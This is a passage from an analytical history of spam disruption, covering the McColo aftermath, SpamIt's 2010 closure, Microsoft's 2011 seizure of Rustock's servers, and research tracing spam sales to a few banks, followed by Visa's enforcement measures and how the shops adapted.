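| February | about 80% | University of Washington | John and colleagues |
| Second half of March | 100% | Google | Google |

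Google's series is the most useful because the same company, with more than 50,000 business customers, measured both the fall and the recovery. Google also described spam as fairly constant before the disconnection, so the old level is a reasonable guess at what would have happened otherwise. If volume fell by 70% and then climbed back evenly over about 18 weeks, which fits the January figure, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the earlier worldwide rate. An effect lasting 18 weeks would be unusually long, since a later statistical study summarised in *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks.

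Mori and colleagues reported a longer effect at the Tokyo company, where spam was still at about half its peak more than four months after the disconnection. However, the company's mail logs have a gap from August to December 2008, and its spam had already fallen by 30% between June and July. The volume in March 2009 was only 23% lower than in July. At another site they studied, which was part of a research network, spam had almost returned to its old level by April.

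### What the spammers had to replace

McColo turned out to be easy to replace, although so much of the spam trade depended on it that it had looked like a chokepoint. Many of its command servers had come from Intercage, another American host, which had gone offline only weeks before. Like other businesses, botnet operators used American hosts because the service was fast, cheap and reliable. When they lost that service, some moved to Russia. In the profit equation, the disconnection cut the number of messages sent but not the number of buyers, the price of the pills or the commission. Any operator who could reach his infected computers again could expect to earn about as much per message as before.

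The operators also became harder to disconnect. Two months later, a researcher at the security company SecureWorks told eWeek that Rustock seemed to be relying more on domain names and less on fixed addresses, which makes it easier to switch servers. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less mail, or running their botnets below capacity to avoid drawing attention to another host. By then Cutwail had become the largest botnet on SecureWorks' list, with 175,000 computers.

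Spamhaus had expected the gangs to infect many new computers to replace those they could no longer reach, and this may have happened. In *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) used a security company's records of which addresses sent spam. They found that spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it, but the number of sources identified as spammers kept growing and total volume recovered.

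Srizbi did not last much longer. Mori and colleagues found that the older and far more common version of its program disappeared on the day of the disconnection. A newer version returned two weeks later but never spread as widely. In February 2009, Microsoft added Srizbi to the removal tool it distributes with Windows updates, and according to Stern this cleaned up nearly all remaining infections within weeks. Srizbi's owners apparently did not try to recover what was left.

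Stern argued that cleaning infected computers might achieve more than cutting off their servers, though he thought it too early to judge. Sources disagree on total spam volume. IronPort, where Stern worked, saw it fall to the level of mid-2007 after Microsoft's update. Google, publishing six days after Stern's paper, reported that volume grew by an average of 1.2% a day over the quarter and was back at its old level by late March. DiBenedetto and colleagues also found a full recovery, so Google's figures are more likely to be right. If so, Microsoft helped to finish off what had been the world's largest spam botnet, but other botnets took over its share of the business within about a month.

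## The closure of SpamIt and the seizure of Rustock, 2010–2011

When McColo went offline in 2008, botnet operators lost their servers but kept the programmes that paid them. The reverse happened on 1 October 2010, when SpamIt, an affiliate programme that paid for much of the world's pharmacy spam, stopped taking business while many of the botnets advertising for it still worked. On 16 March 2011, Microsoft used a court order to seize the command servers of Rustock, the largest of those botnets.

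### What SpamIt paid for

SpamIt's shops mostly used the name Canadian Pharmacy, though the pills generally came from India or China. SpamIt was an invitation-only programme for email spammers. Its sister programme, GlavMed, was open to anyone and relied mainly on manipulating search results. SpamIt's records became public because of a feud with a competing programme, Rx-Promotion, in which people on each side leaked the other's data. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues used the leaked database to count 535,365 customers and $92 million in sales between June 2007 and April 2010. Spammers usually received 30 to 40% of each sale.

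Three of the accounts apparently belonged to Rustock's operators. McCoy and colleagues put the accounts' commissions at over $1.9 million. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Hunting Rustock Controllers* (2011) gives $2.14 million over three and a half years.

Both sums are small for a botnet of Rustock's size. THE Journal's *Spam Dominates E-Mail, Grows 14 Percent in 2010* (2010) reported an estimate by M86 Security, formerly Marshal8e6, that Rustock sent 43% of all spam in the first half of 2010. If SpamIt paid commission at the average rate for the two sister programmes, about 36%, it paid out about $33 million in total, and Rustock's operators received about 6% of that. They probably also rented the botnet to other SpamIt members, who collected the commission themselves. In that case, SpamIt's closure would have cost them rent as well as commission.

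### Why it closed

In late September 2010, SpamIt posted a notice blaming "numerous negative events" and growing attention to the programme. It promised to pay what it owed and asked its members to move to other programmes by 1 October. KrebsOnSecurity's *Spam Affiliate Program Spamit.com to Close* (2010) lists some of these events, including a Russian magazine article that identified the alleged head of GlavMed.

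Chat logs that leaked a year later contain a more detailed explanation. KrebsOnSecurity's *Pharma Wars, Part II* (2011) published a translated conversation from 28 August 2010, apparently between Igor Gusev, the alleged owner of both programmes, and his associate Dmitry Stupin. Gusev declined to confirm that the logs were genuine, and his lawyer had earlier denied that Gusev owned SpamIt.

In the conversation, Gusev reports that a rival has given their database of 900,000 records to the American authorities. He fears that proof of a single sale could bring five years in prison. Stupin replies that prosecutors will take less interest in them if they shut down. He adds that the business is failing anyway, with $800,000 in its account against debts of $1.25 million, and that card payments have become unreliable. It seems that fear of prison was the main reason for closing and that money trouble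 made the decision easier. The closure can show how spammers react when a programme stops paying them, but it isn't a clear example of banks shutting one down.

### The fall in October

Spam volume fell within days. KrebsOnSecurity's *Spam Volumes Dip After Spamit.com Closure* (2010) reports that M86 measured a drop of about 40% and McAfee a drop of 27%. Rashid's *Largest Canadian Pharmacy Spammer Spamit Shuts Down* (2010) gives Cisco's figure as 20%. Cisco also found no spam for Canadian Pharmacy after 4 October.

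The companies disagreed about which botnet had gone quiet. M86 no longer found any Rustock spam in its traps (mailboxes set up to collect spam). McAfee said it was Pushdo, the network behind Cutwail, that had gone quiet. A Russian source told Krebs that Rustock's author was amused that M86 kept attributing Pushdo's spam to his botnet. M86 rechecked its data and stood by its account.

IT Pro's *October spam levels plummet* reported that Symantec saw both botnets drop sharply on 3 October. Symantec's analysis in ITBusiness.ca adds that Cutwail was back to normal within days, and that Grum, another large botnet, did not dip that day. One would expect this pattern if the closure of SpamIt hit some operators harder than others, but it doesn't prove that the closure caused the drop.

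Some observers had expected the drop to be brief. The filtering company Commtouch, later renamed Cyren, had often seen botnets or spammers shut down with no lasting effect, so it waited several weeks before judging the drop. Spam was still down in the last week of October.

### A working botnet that stops sending

On 25 December, Rustock stopped sending spam almost completely. Symantec's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* (2011) reported that daily spam worldwide fell from 80.2 billion messages to 33.5 billion over the holiday. Rustock had been sending about 44.1 billion a day, so its shutdown alone could account for nearly the whole drop. Two other botnets also stopped, but each had sent less than 0.5% of all spam.

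Symantec found no sign that police or anyone else had disrupted Rustock. In KrebsOnSecurity's *Taking Stock of Rustock* (2011), Phil Hay of M86 said that infected computers were still contacting their command servers and receiving instructions. The computers were now committing click fraud, in which software imitates people clicking on advertisements so that the advertiser pays for each click.

When Hay went back to traffic recorded in December, he found the same fake clicks, which he had missed among the much larger volume of spam. This suggests that Rustock's operators had already been running both businesses and had stopped only the spam, whereas Krebs described a shift to other ways of making money.

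The spam resumed on 10 January 2011. Nisbet and Sergeant of Symantec reported that their traps received about 98% more spam in the first ten hours than in the same hours the day before. The new messages advertised Pharmacy Express, the brand of the Mailien programme, instead of Canadian Pharmacy.

This is the most direct evidence in the history of spam that money determined volume. After McColo, the operators could not send because they had lost contact with their infected computers. In the winter of 2010, they still had the computers, the software and the address lists, and the filters had not suddenly improved. But SpamIt no longer paid them, so the commission *c* in the profit equation had fallen to zero, and sending spam for it would have been pointless even if it cost nothing. When Rustock began sending again, it advertised a different shop.

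M86 lost sight of Rustock's spam within days of SpamIt's closure, but Symantec described the botnet as continuously active until December. If Symantec is right, Rustock sent less spam on 3 October but did not stop until 12 weeks after the closure, which makes it hard to attribute the stop to the closure alone. The three accounts linked to Rustock also had counterparts at Rx-Promotion that earned about $200,000 in 2010, so the operators already had another programme to work with. McCoy and colleagues note that spammers can change programmes easily.

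Alex Cox of the security company NetWitness suggested in BBC News' *Global drop in spam e-mail is 'short lived'* that the Christmas silence may have been a holiday. A second Commtouch post, published by Cyren, noted that the quiet period ran from Christmas to just after Russian Orthodox Christmas on 7 January. Paul Wood of Symantec disagreed with Cox because spamming is mostly automated. He thought that Rustock's owners had rented it to new customers, which would explain the change of shop. The two explanations are compatible, and the partial fall in October is better evidence for the effect of money than the complete stop at Christmas.

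SpamIt's members may have found it easy to change programmes, but they apparently struggled to find one that paid as well. Kaspersky Lab's *A Short, Sharp Shock for Spam* tracked what spam advertised that autumn. Pharmacy spam fell from 31% to 21% of the total in one week in late September. Fake luxury goods more than doubled to about 20%, then fell to little more than 5% by the end of October. Online casinos passed 15% in early November and had nearly vanished by the end of the month. Kaspersky interpreted these swings as spammers trying one product after another and finding that none paid well enough.

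These percentages are useful mainly for showing the direction of change, since Kaspersky put pharmacy spam at 13.5% in late January while Symantec put it at 59.1% for the month.

### The other causes that autumn

Two police operations and the shutdown of another botnet's servers also took place between August and November. Kaspersky's figures for total spam volume, rescaled here so that mid-August is 100, show how closely the events overlap.

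| Date | Preceding events | Spam volume |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2010 | | 100 |
| 30 August | Shutdown of Cutwail's command servers | 85 |
| 24 October | Closure of SpamIt | about 75 |
| Around the end of October | Dutch shutdown of the Bredolab botnet; Moscow police case against Gusev | about 50 |
| Mid-November | | about 75 |

Between the end of August and 24 October, volume in this series fell by about a tenth. Even if SpamIt's closure caused the whole decline, its effect was much smaller than the drops of 20 to 40% that other companies measured in early October. Kaspersky's customers may have received different mail, or spammers may have made up some of the loss within three weeks. Kaspersky thought spammers had recovered from the closure by mid-October, when pharmacy spam began rising again.

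The causes are also connected. KrebsOnSecurity (2010) reported that the man arrested in Armenia as Bredolab's suspected operator appeared to have found many of his customers as a SpamIt affiliate. Kaspersky suspected that some botnet owners were lying low after the arrests. Fear of the police could therefore have reduced spam both by closing the programme that paid for it and by making the senders more cautious.

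Symantec called SpamIt's closure only "partially responsible" for the disruption and also pointed to a reorganisation of the pharmacy business. M86 attributed a larger decline to both the closure and the action against botnets. By the end of the year, M86's index was at a third of its June level, according to Security Today's *Even With Drop In Spam, Cybercriminals Gaining Ground* (2011).

### Seizing Rustock's servers

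Microsoft had already used the courts against a botnet in February 2010, when it gained control of 276 domain names used by Waledac. Taking domain names would not have been enough to stop Rustock, which still contacted its servers mainly at fixed numerical addresses, as it had in 2008, so Microsoft had to seize the servers themselves.

Microsoft's lawyers relied on the Lanham Act, the American trademark law, which companies normally use against sellers of counterfeit goods such as handbags. In some cases, it lets them seize infringing goods without warning, with a hearing several days later. Rustock's spam misused the trademarks of Microsoft, in fake lottery announcements, and of Pfizer, the maker of Viagra. KrebsOnSecurity's *Homegrown: Rustock Botnet Fed by U.S. Firms* (2011) describes Microsoft's argument, which a federal judge accepted, that the command servers would hold message templates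 containing those trademarks and were therefore evidence.

On 16 March, Microsoft staff and US marshals went to five hosting companies in seven American cities. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) gives the number of command servers as 96. Internet providers cut off the addresses at the same time, and Dutch police helped with servers in the Netherlands.

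McColo's customers had briefly regained access to their servers when the company bought a new connection, but this time the servers had been seized. Microsoft also won control of more than 1,500 domain names that the infected computers might try next, and worked with authorities in China to block further registrations there. It bought some other names, but also asked registries to block them to avoid the costs that had forced FireEye to give up against Srizbi.

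The operation took about six months to prepare, partly because the hosting companies had not acted on their own. The command servers had been running for an average of 251 days. A reseller who had rented out about a third of them told Krebs he had received only two complaints. The technical chief of one host, which had 16 of the servers, said he had never heard of Rustock. Spamhaus and another monitoring group, Shadowserver, replied that they had sent the company several reports.

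Mark Rasch, a former federal computer-crime prosecutor, objected to treating hard drives like counterfeit handbags, because a drive may hold information unrelated to the case. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) explains that the company wanted to keep the operators from quickly moving to new servers.

Rustock's operators were not arrested, but they did not regain control of the botnet, and owners gradually cleaned their infected computers. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that Microsoft counted more than 1.6 million infected systems at the end of March and just over 700,000 in June.

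### How much spam disappeared in March

KrebsOnSecurity's *Rustock Botnet Flatlined, Spam Volumes Plummet* (2011) reports that one monitor's count of Rustock's output fell from between 1,000 and 2,000 messages a second to one or two. The effect on total spam is less certain. Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) reports that drop for 15 to 17 March, and gives an average of 52 billion messages a day in the week before the seizure and about 33 billion in the days after it.

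That is a drop of 19 billion, although Symantec estimated that Rustock had been sending at most 13.82 billion a day. Either Symantec underestimated Rustock's volume or other senders also sent less that week. Rustock sent its mail in bursts, which makes any daily figure uncertain. According to the Composite Blocking List, these bursts regularly made up 80% of all spam while they lasted.

Estimates of the Rustock takedown's effect on spam volume varied by source, as they had with McColo. IT Pro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reported that IBM measured a fall of 35 to 40%. Kaspersky Lab's *Spam report* (2011) put the fall at about 15% between 17 and 20 March, with volume rising again on 22 March. Commtouch at first saw no significant reduction.

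eWeek reported that spam volume for March as a whole was only about 2% lower, which would mean that other botnets replaced nearly everything Rustock had sent. This appears to be a misreading. The *MessageLabs Intelligence Report* (2011) for March gives a spam *share* of 79.3%, down 2.0 percentage points from February. If the amount of wanted mail stayed the same, a drop from 81.3% to 79.3% means about 12% less spam. The seizure came halfway through the month, so this would fit a fall of roughly a quarter in the second half.

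Other botnets replaced part of the lost spam volume. Symantec singled out Bagle, which was sending 8.31 billion messages a day and had become the most active spam botnet of 2011. But Bagle had already overtaken Rustock in January, when it sent 20% of all spam and Rustock sent 17.5%. Much of Bagle's growth therefore came before the seizure and cannot have been a response to it.

Spam did not climb back as it had after McColo. Later in 2011, Scientific American reported that spam's share of email, as measured by Symantec, had fallen to 70.5%, its lowest in three years. KrebsOnSecurity's *Spam Volumes: Past & Present, Global & Local* (2013) used Symantec's data to show that monthly spam volumes ranged from peaks of 6 trillion messages down to just under 1 trillion. A trillion a month is about 33 billion a day, the level immediately after the seizure.

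### Two events in six months

Symantec's daily estimates allow a rough comparison of the stages.

| Period | Spam per day | Preceding events |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 230 billion | |
| Before Christmas 2010 | 80.2 billion | Action against Cutwail and Bredolab; closure of SpamIt |
| Christmas holiday | 33.5 billion | Rustock's silence |
| Week before 16 March 2011 | 52 billion | Rustock's return with a new shop |
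| Days after 16 March | 33 billion | Seizure of Rustock's servers |

About three quarters of the fall in spam from 230 to 33 billion messages came before Christmas, while Rustock was still sending spam. The seizure accounts for about a tenth of the fall. But July 2010 was an unusually high starting point, and if the fall is measured from the 2009 average of 107 billion, the seizure accounts for about a quarter.

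SpamIt's closure is evidence that spam can fall by a fifth or more without anyone interfering with a botnet. It provides little evidence about how long such a drop lasts, because Rustock had a new payer by January. The seizure showed that defenders could permanently shut down the largest spam botnet. It also provided some evidence that other spam did not quickly replace Rustock's, since total spam was about as low after the seizure as during Rustock's holiday silence 11 weeks earlier.

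But SpamIt had already closed when Microsoft seized Rustock. After McColo was disconnected, other botnets could take over the lost business because SpamIt was still paying commissions, and spam recovered in about four months. It didn't recover after the Rustock seizure. Microsoft's operation was more thorough than the McColo disconnection, but spammers also had less reason to build a replacement. If SpamIt had stayed open, another botnet might have filled the gap by the summer. Rustock might also have returned to full strength for Pharmacy Express if Microsoft had left it alone, since Symantec expected it to send 67 billion messages on its first day back. Separating the two effects requires estimating what spam volume would have been without each event, as the later statistical study of takedowns attempts to do.

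## Tracing spam sales to a few banks, and closing the accounts

SpamIt's owners apparently closed their programme because they feared prison, so the closure is poor evidence of what banks can do. In two more direct studies, researchers ordered goods from shops that spammers advertised and used card issuers' records to identify the bank that received each payment. Levchenko and colleagues published the first study in May 2011 and argued that banks were the most vulnerable part of the spam business. Later that year, Visa and several trademark owners began to act against the shops' merchant accounts, and some of the same researchers measured the effects in the second study.

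### From a billion links to 45 programmes

Levchenko and colleagues collected links from seven outside feeds and from captive copies of botnet programs. Fewer than a tenth were unique. The links led to 17.8 million domains, but 13.6 million of those came from the Rustock botnet, whose operators were filling its spam with made-up domain names to clutter the blocklists. The researchers visited 3.5 million domains, which covered 98% of the links.

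The researchers then worked out which shops belonged to the same business. Affiliate programmes give spammers ready-made templates, so two shops in one programme usually have very similar code. Their software broke each page into four-character fragments and grouped pages that shared roughly three quarters of their fragments. The researchers used keywords such as "Viagra" and "Rolex" to identify the groups that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or software. Finally, they wrote rules by hand to recognise each programme's templates, using the shops' full source code for GlavMed and RX-Promotion.

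This produced 45 programmes and shop brands, which accounted for 38% of all the links. Pharmacies made up 93% of the spam for these goods, replicas almost 5% and software 2%. The study left out pornography and gambling, two other popular categories.

The researchers tried to place 120 orders. For each one they used a different prepaid Visa card and an internet address near the delivery address, so that the shops' fraud checks would not reject it. The card issuer approved 76 orders, 56 payments were completed and 49 orders arrived. To stay within the law, they bought only non-prescription products, and software they already had a licence for. They paid no programme more than $277.

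### How three banks reached 95%

The 76 approved orders went through only 13 banks. To estimate each bank's share of spam, Levchenko and colleagues assumed that a programme used the same bank for all its shops. Their repeat orders confirmed this, with two exceptions. They then weighted each programme by its share of the spam in the outside feeds. They left out the captive botnets because a single botnet may advertise mostly one programme.

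Adding up the programmes' shares for the three largest banks gives these totals, to the nearest half point:

| Bank | Country | Main programmes | Share of spam for the goods studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank | Azerbaijan | RX-Promotion, Mailien, GlavMed | 62.5% |
| St Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank | St Kitts and Nevis | ZedCash | 17.5% |
| DnB Nord | Latvia | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 15% |

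The St Kitts figure of 17.5% is the least certain. The purchases linked that bank to six of ZedCash's smaller brands, which together accounted for less than 1% of the spam. The rest of the figure is correct only if ZedCash used the same bank for its bigger brands, such as the herbal remedy Dr. Maxman. This is plausible, since ZedCash's replica and herbal shops were all still using one bank four months later.

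The finding also covers only spam for the three kinds of goods, though the headline of Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) applies the figure to all spam. The article itself points out that much spam doesn't sell anything directly and that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, so closing three banks would not end spam.

### What each part cost to replace

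A few suppliers also dominated domain registration and web hosting. The Russian registrar NauNet had registered almost 40% of the domains, and just 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam. Despite this concentration, hosting was not a chokepoint, because spammers could replace a host more quickly and cheaply than a bank.

| | Possible suppliers | Price | Time to replace |
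|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | About 900 registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies, and millions of infected computers | From $30 a month for a bulletproof virtual server; $5 to $200 per thousand infected computers | On demand |
| Merchant account | The few banks that accept high-risk shops | Setup fees, plus money that the old bank may keep | At least five days through a middleman; days or weeks directly with a bank |

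Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering from the main programmes for four months and found only one new bank, Bank Standard in Azerbaijan. They took this as evidence that few banks would accept the business.

But the same orders showed that programmes could replace even the most important bank. RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, which together had almost 60% of the spam, all switched from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard around 25 January 2011. This was months before the study named Azerigazbank publicly, so publicity can't have been the reason. Three competing programmes were unlikely to have picked the same new bank in the same week by coincidence, so they probably shared a payment company that moved them all at once. If so, the middleman who knew which banks to approach may have been the hardest thing to replace.

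### How a card payment works

The second study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), explains the payment system in detail. A Visa or Mastercard purchase involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, the card network, the acquiring bank and the merchant.

1. The cardholder types the card number into the merchant's payment page, and the merchant passes it to the acquiring bank with the price.
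2. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which the network recognises from the first six digits of the card number.
3. The issuing bank checks whether the cardholder has enough money or credit. It can also see which acquiring bank sent the request, from which country, and a four-digit code for the merchant's type of business (5912 means a pharmacy). If it approves, it reserves the money. This is called authorisation.
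4. About a day later, the acquiring bank collects the money from the issuing bank. This is called settlement.

The request in step 3 also includes an identifier for the merchant's account, so anyone who buys from a shop with an issuing bank's help can find out which account the shop uses and which bank holds it. An authorisation is enough, even if the shop never takes the money.

The acquiring bank takes on a risk with every merchant, because buyers can demand a reversal, called a chargeback, many months after they paid. The bank normally recovers the cost from the merchant, but must pay it if the merchant has disappeared. American Banker's *Reducing Risk At Heart Of Visa Acquirer Program* reports that under one of Visa's monitoring schemes, the bank could remain liable for up to 120 days after it closed the account.

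Many banks therefore refuse high-risk businesses such as online pharmacies, and those that accept them charge more. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its sales in processing fees, while a high-risk one might pay 10% or more. The bank or payment company also commonly holds back 10% of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover chargebacks and fines. The merchant can lose all of this money if the bank or payment company receives a complaint of criminal activity.

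The amount at stake at any moment is roughly 10% of monthly sales multiplied by the number of months the banks hold the money. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy and colleagues put the combined sales of GlavMed and SpamIt at $67.7 million in 2009, or about $5.6 million a month. Banks would have been holding about $1.7 million if they kept the money for 90 days, or $3.4 million for 180 days. The programmes' profit was only 10 to 20% of sales, so the larger sum is between a quarter and a half of a year's profit. The two programmes spread their payments over several companies, so they would not have lost all of it at once, but the leaked chats show that their operators planned for the possibility that they would never get it back.

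Large programmes often reached banks through payment companies. Some of these companies ran the sales of several shops through a single merchant account, which the card networks usually prohibit because it hides who is selling. GlavMed and SpamIt tried 21 payment companies over the years, but three processed 84% of the revenue and almost half never handled much money.

RX-Promotion relied mainly on one company for payments. Its accounts show that at one point in 2010 it lost the ability to take card payments for controlled drugs such as oxycodone. It lost those sales and paid large fines. The average commission it paid spammers also rose, because its rates had been lower for controlled drugs than for other products. It made a loss in at least one month that year, whereas in its best month it kept more than 30% of sales as profit.

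### Visa's rules of 2011

Levchenko and colleagues had proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to a list of banks that served spammers. Researchers could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than a programme could find a new bank. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments this way. The researchers thought that pressuring each acquiring bank instead would probably be too slow, and they were not sure the sales were illegal in those banks' countries.

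In practice, the other approach was used. A general blacklist might also have conflicted with the card networks' rules. Visa tells cardholders that an issuing bank may not block all payments from a particular place or type of merchant, except in cases such as a legal requirement or an immediate fraud threat.

From June 2011, Visa's Global Brand Protection Program classified online pharmacies as high-risk. A bank that wanted to sign up new high-risk online merchants needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in Visa's risk programmes. The rules listed unlawful sales of prescription drugs and sales of counterfeit goods as examples of illegal transactions, and raised the fines for banks that allowed them. From December, payment companies that handled high-risk sales also had to register.

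After talks with the payment companies and the White House, trademark owners gained an easier way to complain, which didn't require the police or a court. An owner buys its own brand from a suspicious shop and sends the evidence to Visa, which identifies the acquiring bank. The bank must then dispute the complaint, prevent further sales or pay fines that increase over time (Krebs on Security, 2012). The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade association of brand owners, set up a website where its members could report shops.

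Pharmacy programmes noticed the change in November 2011. A manager of one programme wrote on a Russian forum that Visa had begun to fine merchants $25,000 for every domain that offered brands such as Viagra, and that every sizeable programme had since paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. An average order at SpamIt had been worth about $130. If the programmes of 2011 had similar orders and profit margins, one fine would have cost them the profit from roughly 1,000 to 1,900 orders. The manager added that some banks had stopped accepting pharmacy payments and others accepted far fewer.

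### What happened after a complaint

For *Priceless*, McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 that sold counterfeit software. Over about two years, they attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded. They also learned the dates and targets of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes. The researchers had contributed to some of these complaints themselves, by supplying the IACC with test purchases that several brand owners used as evidence.

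In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Some accounts without complaints lasted far longer. The pharmacy programme 33Drugs, for example, used one Latvian account for over a year. The researchers could not date the closures exactly because they usually ordered from each programme about once a month.

Closing an account did not necessarily stop the programme that used it. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, had one account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived against both in November 2011. It stopped using them within two months and opened new ones at the same two banks. After another round of complaints, it lost those too and opened two in China.

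To see how typical this was, McCoy and colleagues checked how the programme handled the next order after each account went out of use. The table combines some of their categories.

| Next order | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) |
| Different bank | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) |
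| No successful order | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) |
| All accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |

Complaints made programmes change banks. Across both kinds of goods, a later order went through the same bank for only about 10% of the accounts with complaints, compared with 36% of the others. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Changing banks was expensive, because a programme probably forfeited the money its old bank was holding, which in many cases was over $1 million.

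These figures provide much less evidence that complaints put programmes out of business. Of the accounts that received a complaint, 21% had no successful later order, compared with 18% of those that didn't. For pharmacies, the share was lower after a complaint. For software, it was 38% with a complaint and 18% without, but only 16 software accounts received complaints. If complaints had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

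Two features of the study probably make complaints look more effective than they were:

- Brand owners' complaints began in November 2011, so the accounts they closed were mostly near the end of the study. The researchers had less time to find a successful later order from those programmes.
- A failed order did not always mean that a programme had lost its bank. Some shops had become suspicious of test buyers and may have rejected the researchers while still serving real customers.

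### Why software sellers were hit harder

The stronger evidence for software is what the sellers told their own spammers. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the sellers' term for pirated brand-name software). A week later, news appeared on the same forum that all such programmes had closed. Refused orders in the study rose sharply at about the same time.

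One large software manufacturer was responsible for most of this. It complained about every programme that sold its products, and complained again whenever a programme found a new account. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that the manufacturer had acted so quickly that the whole business nearly shut down before anyone understood what was happening. Payment companies that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept a software seller if they knew the account would soon bring a complaint.

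An unrelated banking crisis caused part of the disruption. Until November, four banks handled nearly all the software sales in the study, and the crisis hit one of them, Latvijas Krajbanka, that month. Some programmes survived and gradually spread to eleven other banks, some of them in the United States, which suggests that they were using any bank that would accept them.

Pharmacy programmes faced a less thorough campaign. A medicine shop carries many brands, and each brand's owner has to decide whether to complain. Complaints from a few owners raised a programme's costs but didn't convince banks that its next account would also fail. McCoy and colleagues also considered the pharmacy programmes larger, more sophisticated and more profitable, which would have made it easier for them to absorb the fines and pay for new accounts.

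Complaining cost little in either case, since identifying an account took a purchase of a few tens of dollars. But the account often survived for several weeks after the complaint, while a middleman could supply another in about five days, and a programme such as 33Drugs already had accounts at several banks. The software campaign could therefore work only through repeated complaints.

### How the shops adapted

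Because every complaint began with a test purchase, many shops tried to identify the test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned new customers to ask about their orders. Some refused cards from particular issuing banks, which forced the researchers to find several card issuers. After losing several accounts, the programme 4RX stopped offering Visa payment to American visitors but kept it for Europeans.

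The stricter checks also deterred real buyers. When the programme RxPayouts began to demand a photo ID from new customers in January 2012, one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. A filter that let through a tenth as many messages would reduce his revenue by the same amount. Other programmes served only existing customers, which could mean giving up most of their business, since repeat orders had made up about 30% of sales at the programmes in the leaked records. These are forum posts and estimates rather than measured losses, but they suggest that avoiding test buyers could be almost as costly as losing the account.

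Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programmes selling pirated software removed the complaining company's products and continued to sell other companies' software. Their banks kept the accounts open. In 2012, several pharmacy programmes tried to avoid trademark complaints by selling "sildenafil citrate" instead of Viagra. They may have lost buyers who didn't recognise the name, and it was unclear whether the card networks would accept the change, since the networks could still object to patent infringement or unlawful sale. McCoy and colleagues had no sales figures for either approach.

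Other programmes hid what they were selling. In 2010, about 90% of pharmacy payments in the study had the correct category code, partly because Visa imposed heavy fines for false ones. False codes became common after the new rules singled out pharmacies. Nearly half of the pharmacy payments over the last eight months of the study had one, and about 70% in the last two months. The shops posed as grocers or cosmetics sellers, and one software programme charged customers through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. The false codes did not put buyers off, but they made the accounts easier to close, because a bank could act as soon as it learned of one, without a complaint from a brand owner.

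Shops that could no longer take cards turned to Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin, mostly without success. Savage wrote in the comments on the Krebs article that sales fell by about 90%, because American buyers were not used to paying for such goods in these ways. He listed exceptions, such as addictive painkillers and ransomware, whose victims are frightened enough to learn an unfamiliar payment method.

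### Enforcement after 2012

The brand owners' system has continued. IACC's *RogueBlock*, the web page of its complaint programme, reports that the programme has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts, affecting over 200,000 websites. According to IACC (2023), closed merchants also go into a shared database that banks can check before accepting a new customer. The closure totals don't show how many sellers found another account, and the IACC has an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

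Visa has also extended its controls over banks by replacing the Global Brand Protection Program with the Visa Integrity Risk Program (Visa, 2023). The new program puts online pharmacies in its highest risk category, along with gambling, pornography and dating services. A bank needs separate approval for each of these four types of business before taking on merchants. It must also register every such merchant with Visa, except pharmacies that hold certain accreditations, and confirm once a year that each merchant follows the rules.

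These rules work only if the card networks enforce them. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte*, an investigation of Visa and Mastercard, found that both networks had let merchants with long records of fraud keep doing business. iWorks, an American company that charged customers for things they had not agreed to buy, paid about $5 million in fines in one year and kept operating. Banks had entered its companies 29 times in Mastercard's database of merchants whose accounts had been closed. Visa's head of compliance testified that Visa had not expelled a merchant in at least 16 years, because an online merchant could return under another name.

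Visa and Mastercard do not always act together either. In 2012, Visa cut off FBME, a bank with many high-risk customers, after auditors found that account holders there seemed to be hiding the nature of their business. Mastercard let the bank continue. A merchant that can accept only one of the two cards loses some sales but can still get paid. For GlavMed and SpamIt, Visa had brought in 67% of revenue and Mastercard 23%.

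Visa and Mastercard earn a fee on each sale, while the banks bear the cost of chargebacks, so the networks have little direct financial reason to look for dishonest merchants. In the 2011 campaign, trademark owners did the searching for them and complained again if nothing happened. The people iWorks cheated had no comparable organisation acting for them. Earlier action against pharmacies also lacked this persistence. In 2004, after an inquiry by Congress, a Mastercard executive testified that the company had made banks drop 370 websites that sold illegal drugs. SpamIt opened three years later and easily found customers who could pay by card.

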